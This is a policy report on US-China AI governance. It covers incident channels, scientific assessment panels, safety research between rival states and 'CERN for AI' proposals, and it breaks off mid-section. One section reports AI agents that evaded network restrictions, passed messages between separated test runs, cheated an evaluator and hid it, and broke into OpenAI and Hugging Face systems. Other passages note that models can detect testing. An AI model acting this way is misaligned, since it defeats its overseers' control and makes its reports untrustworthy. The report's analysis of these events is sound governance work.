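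The remaining worry is that a channel will replace firmer limits. In the Caixin column, Gilad Abiri calls the channel a good first step but notes that incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. China and the United States have started with alerts. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council: first narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways to verify them, and then a global alert system.

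Two Cold War cases give some reason to think that limits can follow. The Soviet Union and the United States signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months after the hotline memorandum, and they signed limits on their missiles the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But they were already negotiating the limits in both cases, so the hotline and the naval rules may have contributed little. Trump's reluctance to add AI rules makes a similar sequence less likely now, but it also means that giving up the channel would probably not produce stricter limits.

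## Shared scientific assessment of AI risks

Scientific assessment means judging existing evidence for governments. An incident notice describes one event, but governments that want to agree on limits also need to know what many such events show when combined with laboratory studies and test results.

If governments asked whether AI agents can evade their safeguards, researchers would design experiments to find out, and a safety institute would test particular models. An assessment panel would read the studies and test results, decide how far they agree and explain how much confidence they deserve, without running experiments or tests of its own. A policy adviser might then recommend a response, such as licensing the most capable agents.

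Scientific assessment is hard to keep separate from policy advice. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it, but UN News (2026) reports that when the panel released its first report in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, by contrast, criticizes the panel for describing how few companies control AI without recommending reforms.

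### How the IPCC makes a report

Most proposals for AI start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988 and has 195 member governments. It does no research of its own. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out the process:

1. Governments decide whether they want a report. Experts draft an outline, and governments approve it along with the schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, its elected scientific leadership, selects from these lists and can consider other experts.
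3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research, and outside experts review it.
4. The authors revise the draft and write a Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both.
5. The authors prepare final versions, and governments send written comments on the summary.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line. They then accept the full report without negotiating its wording.

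The IPCC publishes the review comments and the authors' replies. The approval meeting usually takes a week, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, a study based partly on watching these meetings. If delegates cannot agree on a sentence, they take it to a smaller group. If that fails, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. They can't easily rewrite it against the authors' wishes, because that would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2014 delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but relented after the authors threatened to resign.

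Line-by-line approval gives governments shared ownership of the result. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later in climate negotiations. But governments also protect their negotiating positions while they approve the text. De Pryck describes conflicts in 2014 over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which affected the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Line-by-line approval therefore works worst on the questions that matter most to negotiators. For AI, one such question might be which countries' companies release the most dangerous models.

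The process is also slow, taking five to seven years according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double about ten times in six years, so AI systems would be completing tasks roughly a thousand times as long by the end of the process. Authors can add new studies as they write, but governments fix the outline at the beginning. An outline from early 2021 would probably have had no chapter on chatbots like ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022.

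### The 2023 proposal

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published a few days before the Bletchley summit, suggested a faster body modelled loosely on the IPCC. Mustafa Suleyman then ran the AI company Inflection, and the group also included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Their panel would regularly assess what AI could do, how quickly it was improving and what risks it posed, and estimate when it might reach particular milestones. The panel would cover only safety and security and have no power to make rules.

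The proposal left out government approval, the IPCC's most distinctive feature, to keep the panel away from politics. It also included protection for companies' intellectual property so that all the major developers would share detailed information with the panel. This was the most valuable part of the plan, since climate scientists can use public temperature records, but much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. It was also the most awkward part, because readers could not check a conclusion drawn from secret evidence, and a company that disliked the panel's findings could stop sharing. The proposal left funding, governance and international support for later discussion.

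### Two independent reports

Governments at Bletchley commissioned a more modest assessment, now called the International AI Safety Report. The British government set the procedures and gave full editorial control to the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Pouget and colleagues note that the first version used only published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary data. Countries nominated advisers who could comment and dissent. Ireland's adviser dissented, calling the tone too negative.

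The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to the rise of agents that work for long periods with little human oversight, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026).

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members from a list drawn up by the secretary-general, although the United States voted against the appointments. Members serve for three years without pay. They come from 37 countries, including Russia and Iran, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The panel's membership is much wider than that of the network of safety institutes, which excludes China. The panel's mandate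 covers only non-military AI, and no comparable body assesses the evidence on autonomous weapons or targeting software.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Bureau, largely from government nominations | The chair and his team; governments nominate only advisers | The General Assembly |
| Who can change the text | Governments and authors together for the summary, authors for the rest | The chair and the writers | The 40 members |
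| How often it reports | Main reports every five to seven years, special reports in between | Every year | Every year, with short briefs in between |
| Who pays | Two UN agencies, the UN climate convention and voluntary gifts from governments | Mainly the British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor |

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report about three months later, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its central warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The panel (2026) found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do not. It also found that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes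 good test results less reassuring.

Other findings concerned who controls the technology. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves.

The panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may have lost the chance by the time it arrives. Even an annual report has this problem. If task lengths keep doubling every four to seven months, year-old evidence will understate them by a factor of three to eight.

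The panel's main weakness was its limited access to evidence. Its members wrote that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that confidence in safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill. The panel had no better access, because its job is to synthesise existing research. A UN envoy nevertheless said in a UN press release that the realities in the report were "independently verified". That exaggerates what 40 volunteers could do in three months by reviewing other people's research.

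In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the panel warned about developers testing their own models but then relied heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The objection is fair, but it applies more to claims about unreleased models or how well a company's internal safeguards work, because nobody outside the company can easily check them. Outsiders can test released models, and some of the panel's benchmark figures came from the research group Epoch AI.

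### The breach of Hugging Face

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It dealt with a failure that began at OpenAI, which was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

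Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. In this case, all three occurred together outside a laboratory experiment. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), also gives the mundane explanation that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

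The panel concluded that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones. It observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. This is a good argument for the kind of notices that China and the United States have discussed. The panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt, but made no recommendations.

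The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. This was probably honest, but it limits the brief's usefulness to states in a race. A government could accept every finding and still not know whether the shared harm outweighs the gain from racing, and the results of the model by Abraham and colleagues depend on that comparison.

The panel used disclosures by both companies, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. This evidence was better than usual because Hugging Face had its own records, which could be used to check OpenAI's account. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, no outside victim would have had such records. The panel published its brief about two months after the events ended, far faster than the IPCC could have done, but as an unedited advance version. The panel's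 briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel blamed the model for a company's failure. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do when they took a harmful shortcut, because they had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it. Tucker and colleagues also object to language that attributes human motives to software, such as a passage that says agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward. They would rely on legal liability, which gives companies a reason to be careful whether or not the debate over catastrophic risk is settled.

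The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI could have secured its network better, and its agents would still have tended to cheat and hide it. The panel did discuss liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused a harm and of making one firm pay for a very large loss. But the critics are right that emphasis matters. A minister may fund safety research after reading about a misaligned agent, but change the law after reading about a careless company. The panel can influence that choice through the cases it picks and the words it uses, without recommending anything.

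### Independence and legitimacy

Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They recommended a broad UN report, which governments would help write over several years, much as they do at the IPCC, and a yearly report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. There are now two reports, but scientists control the text of both. Bengio also leads or co-leads both, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separately led groups would be.

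Governments chose this arrangement for the UN panel after a dispute. Oweke recounts in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its members, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the dispute well but was not neutral in it. He points out that the founding resolution didn't explain how the panel should set its rules, and that governments have no assembly where they could set them, unlike at the IPCC.

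The case for keeping governments out is strong. A state that can delete a sentence about climate could also delete one about its own AI companies, and approval meetings would add delay in a field where a year makes a large difference. But governments may ignore scientists they cannot question. American opposition is a particular problem because many leading developers are in the United States.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a compromise in which an advisory council would approve each annual report by consensus or a two-thirds majority, so that no single member could block it. It would be easier to copy the IPCC's review process without its approval meeting. Governments would comment on a draft, and the panel would publish the comments with its replies. Governments could then no longer claim that they had been ignored,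 though the review would add some weeks to the schedule.

Independence from companies is a separate problem. Oweke counts four members out of 40 whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and notes that some of those firms have been accused of suppressing unwelcome research by their staff. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but an employee may want to please an employer without being told to.

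The usual defence of including panel members with industry ties is that much of the expertise is in companies. The four such members also cannot outvote the other 36, although they could still soften a sentence because the panel works by broad consensus. The defence would be stronger if they brought inside information, but confidentiality agreements presumably prevent that, so the panel takes on a conflict of interest and gains little access. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* seems to offer a better way to get their knowledge. It would have kept people with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee and allowed up to three people with industry ties in each working group.

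In their July article, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for not publishing declarations of members' interests or how much each donor gave, but said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews authors' declarations in confidence. Either system would be an improvement, and the public one would do more to answer the objection about company employees.

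### Whether assessments change decisions

To show that an assessment changed a decision, one would need a government that acted differently because of it. Britain's net-zero target comes close to being an example. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of warming, the government asked its climate advisers to reconsider the national emissions target. They recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made that law in June 2019. However, ministers had announced months earlier that they would ask for this advice once the report came out, so the IPCC supplied the science and the timing to a government that was already interested.

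The United States responded very differently to the same report. It joined in approving the summary, then stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Kuwait, Russia and Saudi Arabia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Campaigners have since used IPCC summaries as evidence in court, so government approval may influence judges more than it influences some of the approving governments.

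There is evidence that officials pay attention to scientific assessments of AI risks, but little evidence that the assessments have changed any government's plans. Singapore's digital minister and the director of the UK's AI safety institute publicly discussed the International AI Safety Report in February 2026. The UN panel's preliminary report served as background for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI in September.

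Bessent made the American proposal for an AI incident channel with China on 20 September, a day before the panel's brief on the same danger came out. The breach itself is a likelier influence on the proposal than the brief, because METR had published its investigation in August.

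## Safety research between rival states

An assessment panel can only judge existing research. Scientific cooperation between rivals means sharing some research, or doing it together, while their governments go on competing. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties pursue a common goal separately, from collaboration, where they work jointly. The risk depends on what the parties exchange as well as how they cooperate.

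| What changes hands | Example | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | American and Chinese academics write a paper together | An early look at something the public will soon have |
| Methods | Two institutes agree how to run and score a test | Ways of getting more out of a model |
| Data and tools | Institutes share test questions or testing software | Sensitive questions, or a chance to plant a flaw |
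| People | Researchers visit or join a foreign laboratory | Know-how that nobody has written down |
| Access to models | One developer tests another's model | The model's abilities and weak points |

American and Chinese researchers routinely work together, more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' largest foreign partner. Most American research on AI safety still has no foreign co-author.

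Even companies in the same country find it difficult to arrange access to each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's models again in 2026.

### Safety knowledge that helps a rival

Knowledge about safety can make a model more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. It made models less likely to give harmful answers and also much more useful, which helped turn them into commercial products.

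Testing methods can have the same effect. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators use techniques such as telling it to reason step by step, as the American team did in the safety institutes' pilot. Developers have since built this technique into their models, so a government that had shared it as a testing method would also have shared a way to improve performance.

Other safety research reveals weaknesses. A study of how agents escape from a closed test network shows the network's owner what to repair, but it also shows attackers what to try on unrepaired networks.

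### What the 2025 study found

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge.
- It could expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

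They then rate four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers that run it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
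|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification is rated nearly as low because it only has to confirm a claim that one side has already made. Infrastructure is rated riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train weapons software. Evaluations of biological or cyberattack abilities draw on specialist knowledge that governments want to keep to themselves.

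The study concludes that verification and protocols are easier places to begin than the other two areas, but it does not rule those out. Its ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they cover only risks, not benefits. An area could therefore be safe to share because it contains little of value, which is a real concern with protocols. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rate some risks differently, particularly the risk of depending on foreign hardware.

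### Trying the ratings on two examples

Two countries could promise that their developers will not train models on certain dangerous data. To let others check this, a developer could declare its training data and save a copy of the model at regular intervals. A checker would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training with the declared data and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. If one interval in 20 were faked, and repeating a faked interval always exposed it, checking 60 intervals would catch the developer about 95% of the time.

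Scientists from both countries could develop this method on an open model with public data and publish everything, which fits the minimal ratings for capabilities. Using the method on a secret model would be much harder because the checker would need its saved copies. Devices that protect secrets might help.

The risk of a hidden loophole seems more serious than the study rates it. A scientist who learned how to forge a training record could tell the other side or quietly tell his own government. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in the open and paying people who report flaws. This should catch accidental flaws and many deliberate ones, but a government planning to cheat would value a working forgery far more than any plausible reward.

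If two rival states shared a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the questions would reveal which steps experts consider difficult, and the answers would help with those steps. Instructions for getting the best performance from the model would help anyone misusing it. Even the scoring system could guide a government that secretly wanted a model with these abilities.

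A "moderate" rating is probably too low for sharing this whole test and too high for sharing parts of it. The countries could safely agree how many attempts to allow, how to calculate uncertainty and how to compare a model's help with an internet search. They could practise on questions about harmless microbes. Each would then write its own dangerous questions and tell the other only its conclusions. That would lose one of the main benefits of a common test, because neither could check whether the other's questions were hard enough.

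### Pugwash

Scientists from rival countries faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others appealed to scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, which gave its name to the conferences that followed.

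Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, paid for the first meeting, so no government had to sponsor it. Participants did not exchange military secrets. They spoke in private and for themselves, and outsiders could not attribute remarks to them. However, Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend and often repeated its positions.

In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. The Soviet government offered to accept three stations and two or three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least seven inspections. The two governments could not agree, and their treaty of August 1963 left underground tests legal. At later meetings American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet officials at first found this absurd, but in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting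 such defences.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing both treaties and several others. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. That influence is plausible, especially on missile defence, but governments also had their own advisers and strong military and financial reasons to sign. The sealed stations are the clearest example of the meetings' value and limits. Scientists found a technical idea that both sides could discuss, but it didn't settle the political dispute over a handful of inspections.

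### The Group of Scientific Experts

Work on detecting underground nuclear tests became more official in July 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva, at Sweden's proposal, created a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, but seismologists can often tell the two apart by comparing recordings from many places.

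The group tested its system in three large trials. In 1984, 37 countries exchanged mainly basic measurements, such as the time and strength of each tremor. In 1991, participants also exchanged full recordings. In the third trial, which began in January 1995, stations sent data continuously to an experimental centre near Washington. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and its monitoring system drew heavily on the group's work. That system detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton.

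The experts could keep working when relations between their governments were poor because they had been asked only to design and test a method, not to decide whether a ban was desirable or whether the method would be good enough to enforce one. Seismologists were also used to exchanging earthquake data for civilian reasons. But the Soviet Union resisted the routine exchange of full recordings until the mid-1980s, and governments kept their weapon designs and much of their own monitoring secret. Under the treaty, the data centre reports events, but each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

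This is the best precedent for joint research on verification, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several of the countries whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. Research on AI verification also has to solve a harder problem. Seismic waves let a country record a foreign explosion from its own territory without the other country's consent, and a training run sends out no comparable signal.

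### Locks for nuclear weapons

The third precedent involved a safety device, the permissive action link, which is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons based in Europe, partly from fear that a rogue officer or an ally might seize one. An unauthorised Soviet explosion could also have started a war, so Americans had a reason to want Soviet weapons locked.

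One reason to hesitate was that a government confident in its locks may spread its weapons among more units and keep them ready to fire, which could make a rival less safe. A detailed description might also reveal how the weapon works or how to defeat the lock.

The United States decided to share the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, apparently hoping that the Soviet government would notice. Bucknall and colleagues write that the Americans shared basic designs. Both sides could see the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. The Soviet Union later used its own locks, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced them.

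Sharing became harder as the locks became more complex. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials considered giving the locks to Pakistan, but decided that the law did not allow it. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Instead, the United States helped with training and equipment for guarding the arsenal, and Pakistan kept its weapons' locations secret.

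A simple safety technique for AI might be as easy to share as the first locks were. For example, a company could publish a way to stop an agent in an emergency without revealing how it trained the agent. If the technique worked only as part of the company's own software, a rival would have to either trust foreign code or ask for more detail than the company wanted to provide.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

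The nearest equivalent to Pugwash for AI is a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023. Meetings followed in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

Each meeting produced a statement, and most were more specific than the first, which called for global action. In March 2024 the Beijing group proposed prohibiting AI systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. That September the Venice group asked for more research on verification. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the July 2025 Shanghai statement, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese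 vice foreign minister, as well as a researcher at Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026. Its statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, concerns attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. It predicts that within a year, groups with very limited means will gain some cyberattack abilities previously confined to states. It calls on China and the United States in particular to coordinate prevention, and asks governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to legally require testing of the most capable hacking models before release.

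The signatories want each leading country to build its own capacity to test models for dangerous biological abilities. They did not propose that China and the United States do this testing together. Even scientists who strongly favour cooperation therefore seem to accept that each country should run the most sensitive evaluations itself, although they do ask countries to share information about cyber threats.

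IDAIS participants exchange arguments and published evidence, not models or secret data. They have had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues but mentions none with senior American officials, and no dialogue has taken place in the United States.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government organises a larger exchange that focuses on what researchers should work on next. It first met in April 2025 and again on 18–19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that July.

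The contributors included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Officials from Britain, the European Union, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also took part, as did researchers from a think tank under China's industry ministry. The paper lists nobody from a US government body. All contributors took part as individuals, so the signature of an OpenAI or Huawei employee does not commit the company to anything.

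The document sorts research into four groups: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them in use, and preparing society for failures. The last became a separate group in 2026, because misuse and accidents had increased despite efforts to prevent them. Priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and safeguards that are hard to remove from open models.

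The Singapore Consensus bases its case for cooperation on "areas of mutual interest", where a country loses little by sharing. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. The consensus puts some verification methods, risk-management standards and evaluations in this category, and says developers may also gain by sharing the thresholds at which they consider a risk unacceptable. It is more optimistic about evaluations than Bucknall and colleagues are, although it excludes sensitive intellectual property. The two documents share several contributors, including Bengio, so neither independently confirms the other.

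The consensus recommends shared filters to remove material relevant to biological and chemical weapons from training data, but it can be hard to make a filter both precise and safe to share. A filter based on broad topics would be safe to exchange but might remove a lot of useful science. A more precise filter would remove less, but its rules could reveal which details experts consider dangerous.

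Singapore has also organised joint practical work. *Strengthening global AI safety* describes a contest, involving China, India, Japan, South Korea and other countries, in which people tried to make models fail in regional languages and cultural settings. This kind of evaluation needs local knowledge and reveals little about weapons. A bigger step would be a shared facility where researchers from rival countries would work on the same computers.

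### Trust before agreement

Supporters argue that scientists can prepare for an agreement before politicians are ready to make one, and the seismologists are good evidence for this. When formal negotiations on a test ban began in January 1994, governments already had nearly 18 years of technical work and a shared understanding of what instruments could detect. Without that preparation, the treaty would probably have taken longer or had weaker monitoring.

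Exchanges may also strengthen the position of people within each country who care about safety. In 2025, China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by influential Chinese experts, who followed domestic priorities but also took part in a growing international discussion of AI risks. This suggests that foreign contacts helped, but does not show that they were necessary.

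In October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a modest agenda for technical talks between the United States and China, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Experts could compare ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI, test models that behave differently under observation, and build closed environments that actually contain them. None of this would require either country to limit its AI. Both countries have an obvious interest in better containment after OpenAI's agents escaped that summer, and each would mainly use the knowledge to protect itself from its own models.

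At the same event, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution recommended starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. He also thought official talks mattered because Chinese participants need approval from senior leaders. Participants in unofficial dialogues can develop ideas, but they may therefore be unable to exchange anything valuable until a government agrees.

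### Leaks and cover

The most obvious objection to joint safety research is that knowledge could leak. Scientists often learn more from working beside someone than from reading their papers, and export controls do little to stop knowledge from spreading through conversation. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. The United States and China both benefited from the work, but people who trained at the laboratory also went on to build Chinese competitors. A safety laboratory could train a rival's engineers in the same way.

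Suspicion of theft now strengthens the objection. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the September talks took place amid accusations that Chinese companies had stolen American AI. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that leading Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 15% earlier in the year. A smaller lead means there is less to steal, but it may also make American officials more protective of what remains.

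These worries apply much more to people and models than to published methods. Barring a rival's engineers from working inside a frontier developer might protect a great deal, while refusing to discuss how to calculate the uncertainty in a test score would protect almost nothing.

The other objection is that cooperation can give cover to a government that does not intend to restrain itself. In 1961, American senators' staff complained that the Pugwash conferences were useful to Soviet propaganda. In a worse case, the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with an international reputation, had helped persuade the Soviet leadership to expand the programme, and foreign colleagues familiar with his published work had no way of knowing this.

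A scientist's friendliness is poor evidence of what his government is doing, and a signed statement is not much better. Governments can less easily use joint research on verification to mislead others, because it aims to produce a method that doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. If a government praised such research for years but refused to try the results in any of its own data centres, the refusal would give other countries some evidence of its intentions.

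## A common international laboratory

Research exchanges leave every laboratory under national or private control. Some people want governments to build a shared laboratory, which they usually call a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They use the name for at least three different proposed institutions.

One version of a common laboratory is a public research centre that would give scientists enough computing power to build advanced AI outside the large companies. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for Europe. A second version is a safety laboratory that would study models without trying to build the most capable ones. The British think tank Chatham House examines this version most closely. A third is a sole developer, the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute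 (2024) describes a single facility for all frontier training runs, backed by an inspectorate and limits on chip imports for countries that won't commit to safe practices.

| | Public research centre | Safety laboratory | Sole developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the results | The centre, which publishes most models and keeps dangerous ones | Everyone can use its tests and tools; companies still own their models | The project's members, usually governments |
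| Who may enter | Scientists from member countries and partners, with stricter checks for sensitive work | Researchers from many countries | Vetted staff from member countries |
| What happens to private laboratories | They carry on, and can license the centre's models | They carry on, but open their models to its researchers | They stop training frontier models or merge into the project |

Petropoulos and colleagues would start with European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland. The centre would publish its models at first. Once they became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to selected firms, and if they became extremely dangerous, it would run them itself and sell access. The estimated cost is €30–35 billion over the first three years.

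A safety laboratory would be cheaper, but it would depend on companies for models to study. Chatham House sees this dependence as an opportunity because a neutral body might persuade several companies to let it compare their models, a comparison no company could make alone. It also worries that safety researchers would leave the companies, where they can watch risks develop.

### What made CERN possible

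After the Second World War, physicists including Niels Bohr wanted to rebuild European science, and the accelerators they needed cost more than any one European country would pay. Twelve countries signed CERN's convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. The founders had also considered a nuclear reactor, but governments preferred to keep reactors in their national programmes. Under the convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

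Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists. A simple majority settles most questions. Contributions are based on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the budget, but much smaller countries can still outvote it.

The publication rule depends heavily on the subject. A published AI model can give a rival both military and commercial help, whereas a published measurement of a particle's mass gives it little of either. Equal voting also depends on the subject. If Germany loses a vote at CERN, an experiment it wanted may have to wait, but a country that had handed over its best AI laboratories could lose control of something it considered vital to its defence. Sharing costs by national income would work for almost any project.

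The leading AI companies also don't need to pool money for equipment, as CERN's members do, although universities do need to share computers. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, roughly 50 times CERN's annual budget.

*Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) concludes from CERN's history that a similar laboratory for AI risks is unlikely to work. Frazier prefers a body like the IPCC, which would cost less and suit a field whose researchers work in many places. He is probably right that it would be easier to create, but an assessment panel runs no experiments, so it could not supply the research on risks that he says is missing.

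### Slow fusion and fast satellites

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, shows how slow and expensive a joint project between rivals can be. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement only in 2006, after a long dispute over whether to build it in France or Japan. The planners then expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the reactor to start in 2016. By 2024 the cost had passed €20 billion, and the managers had delayed the start of research to 2034.

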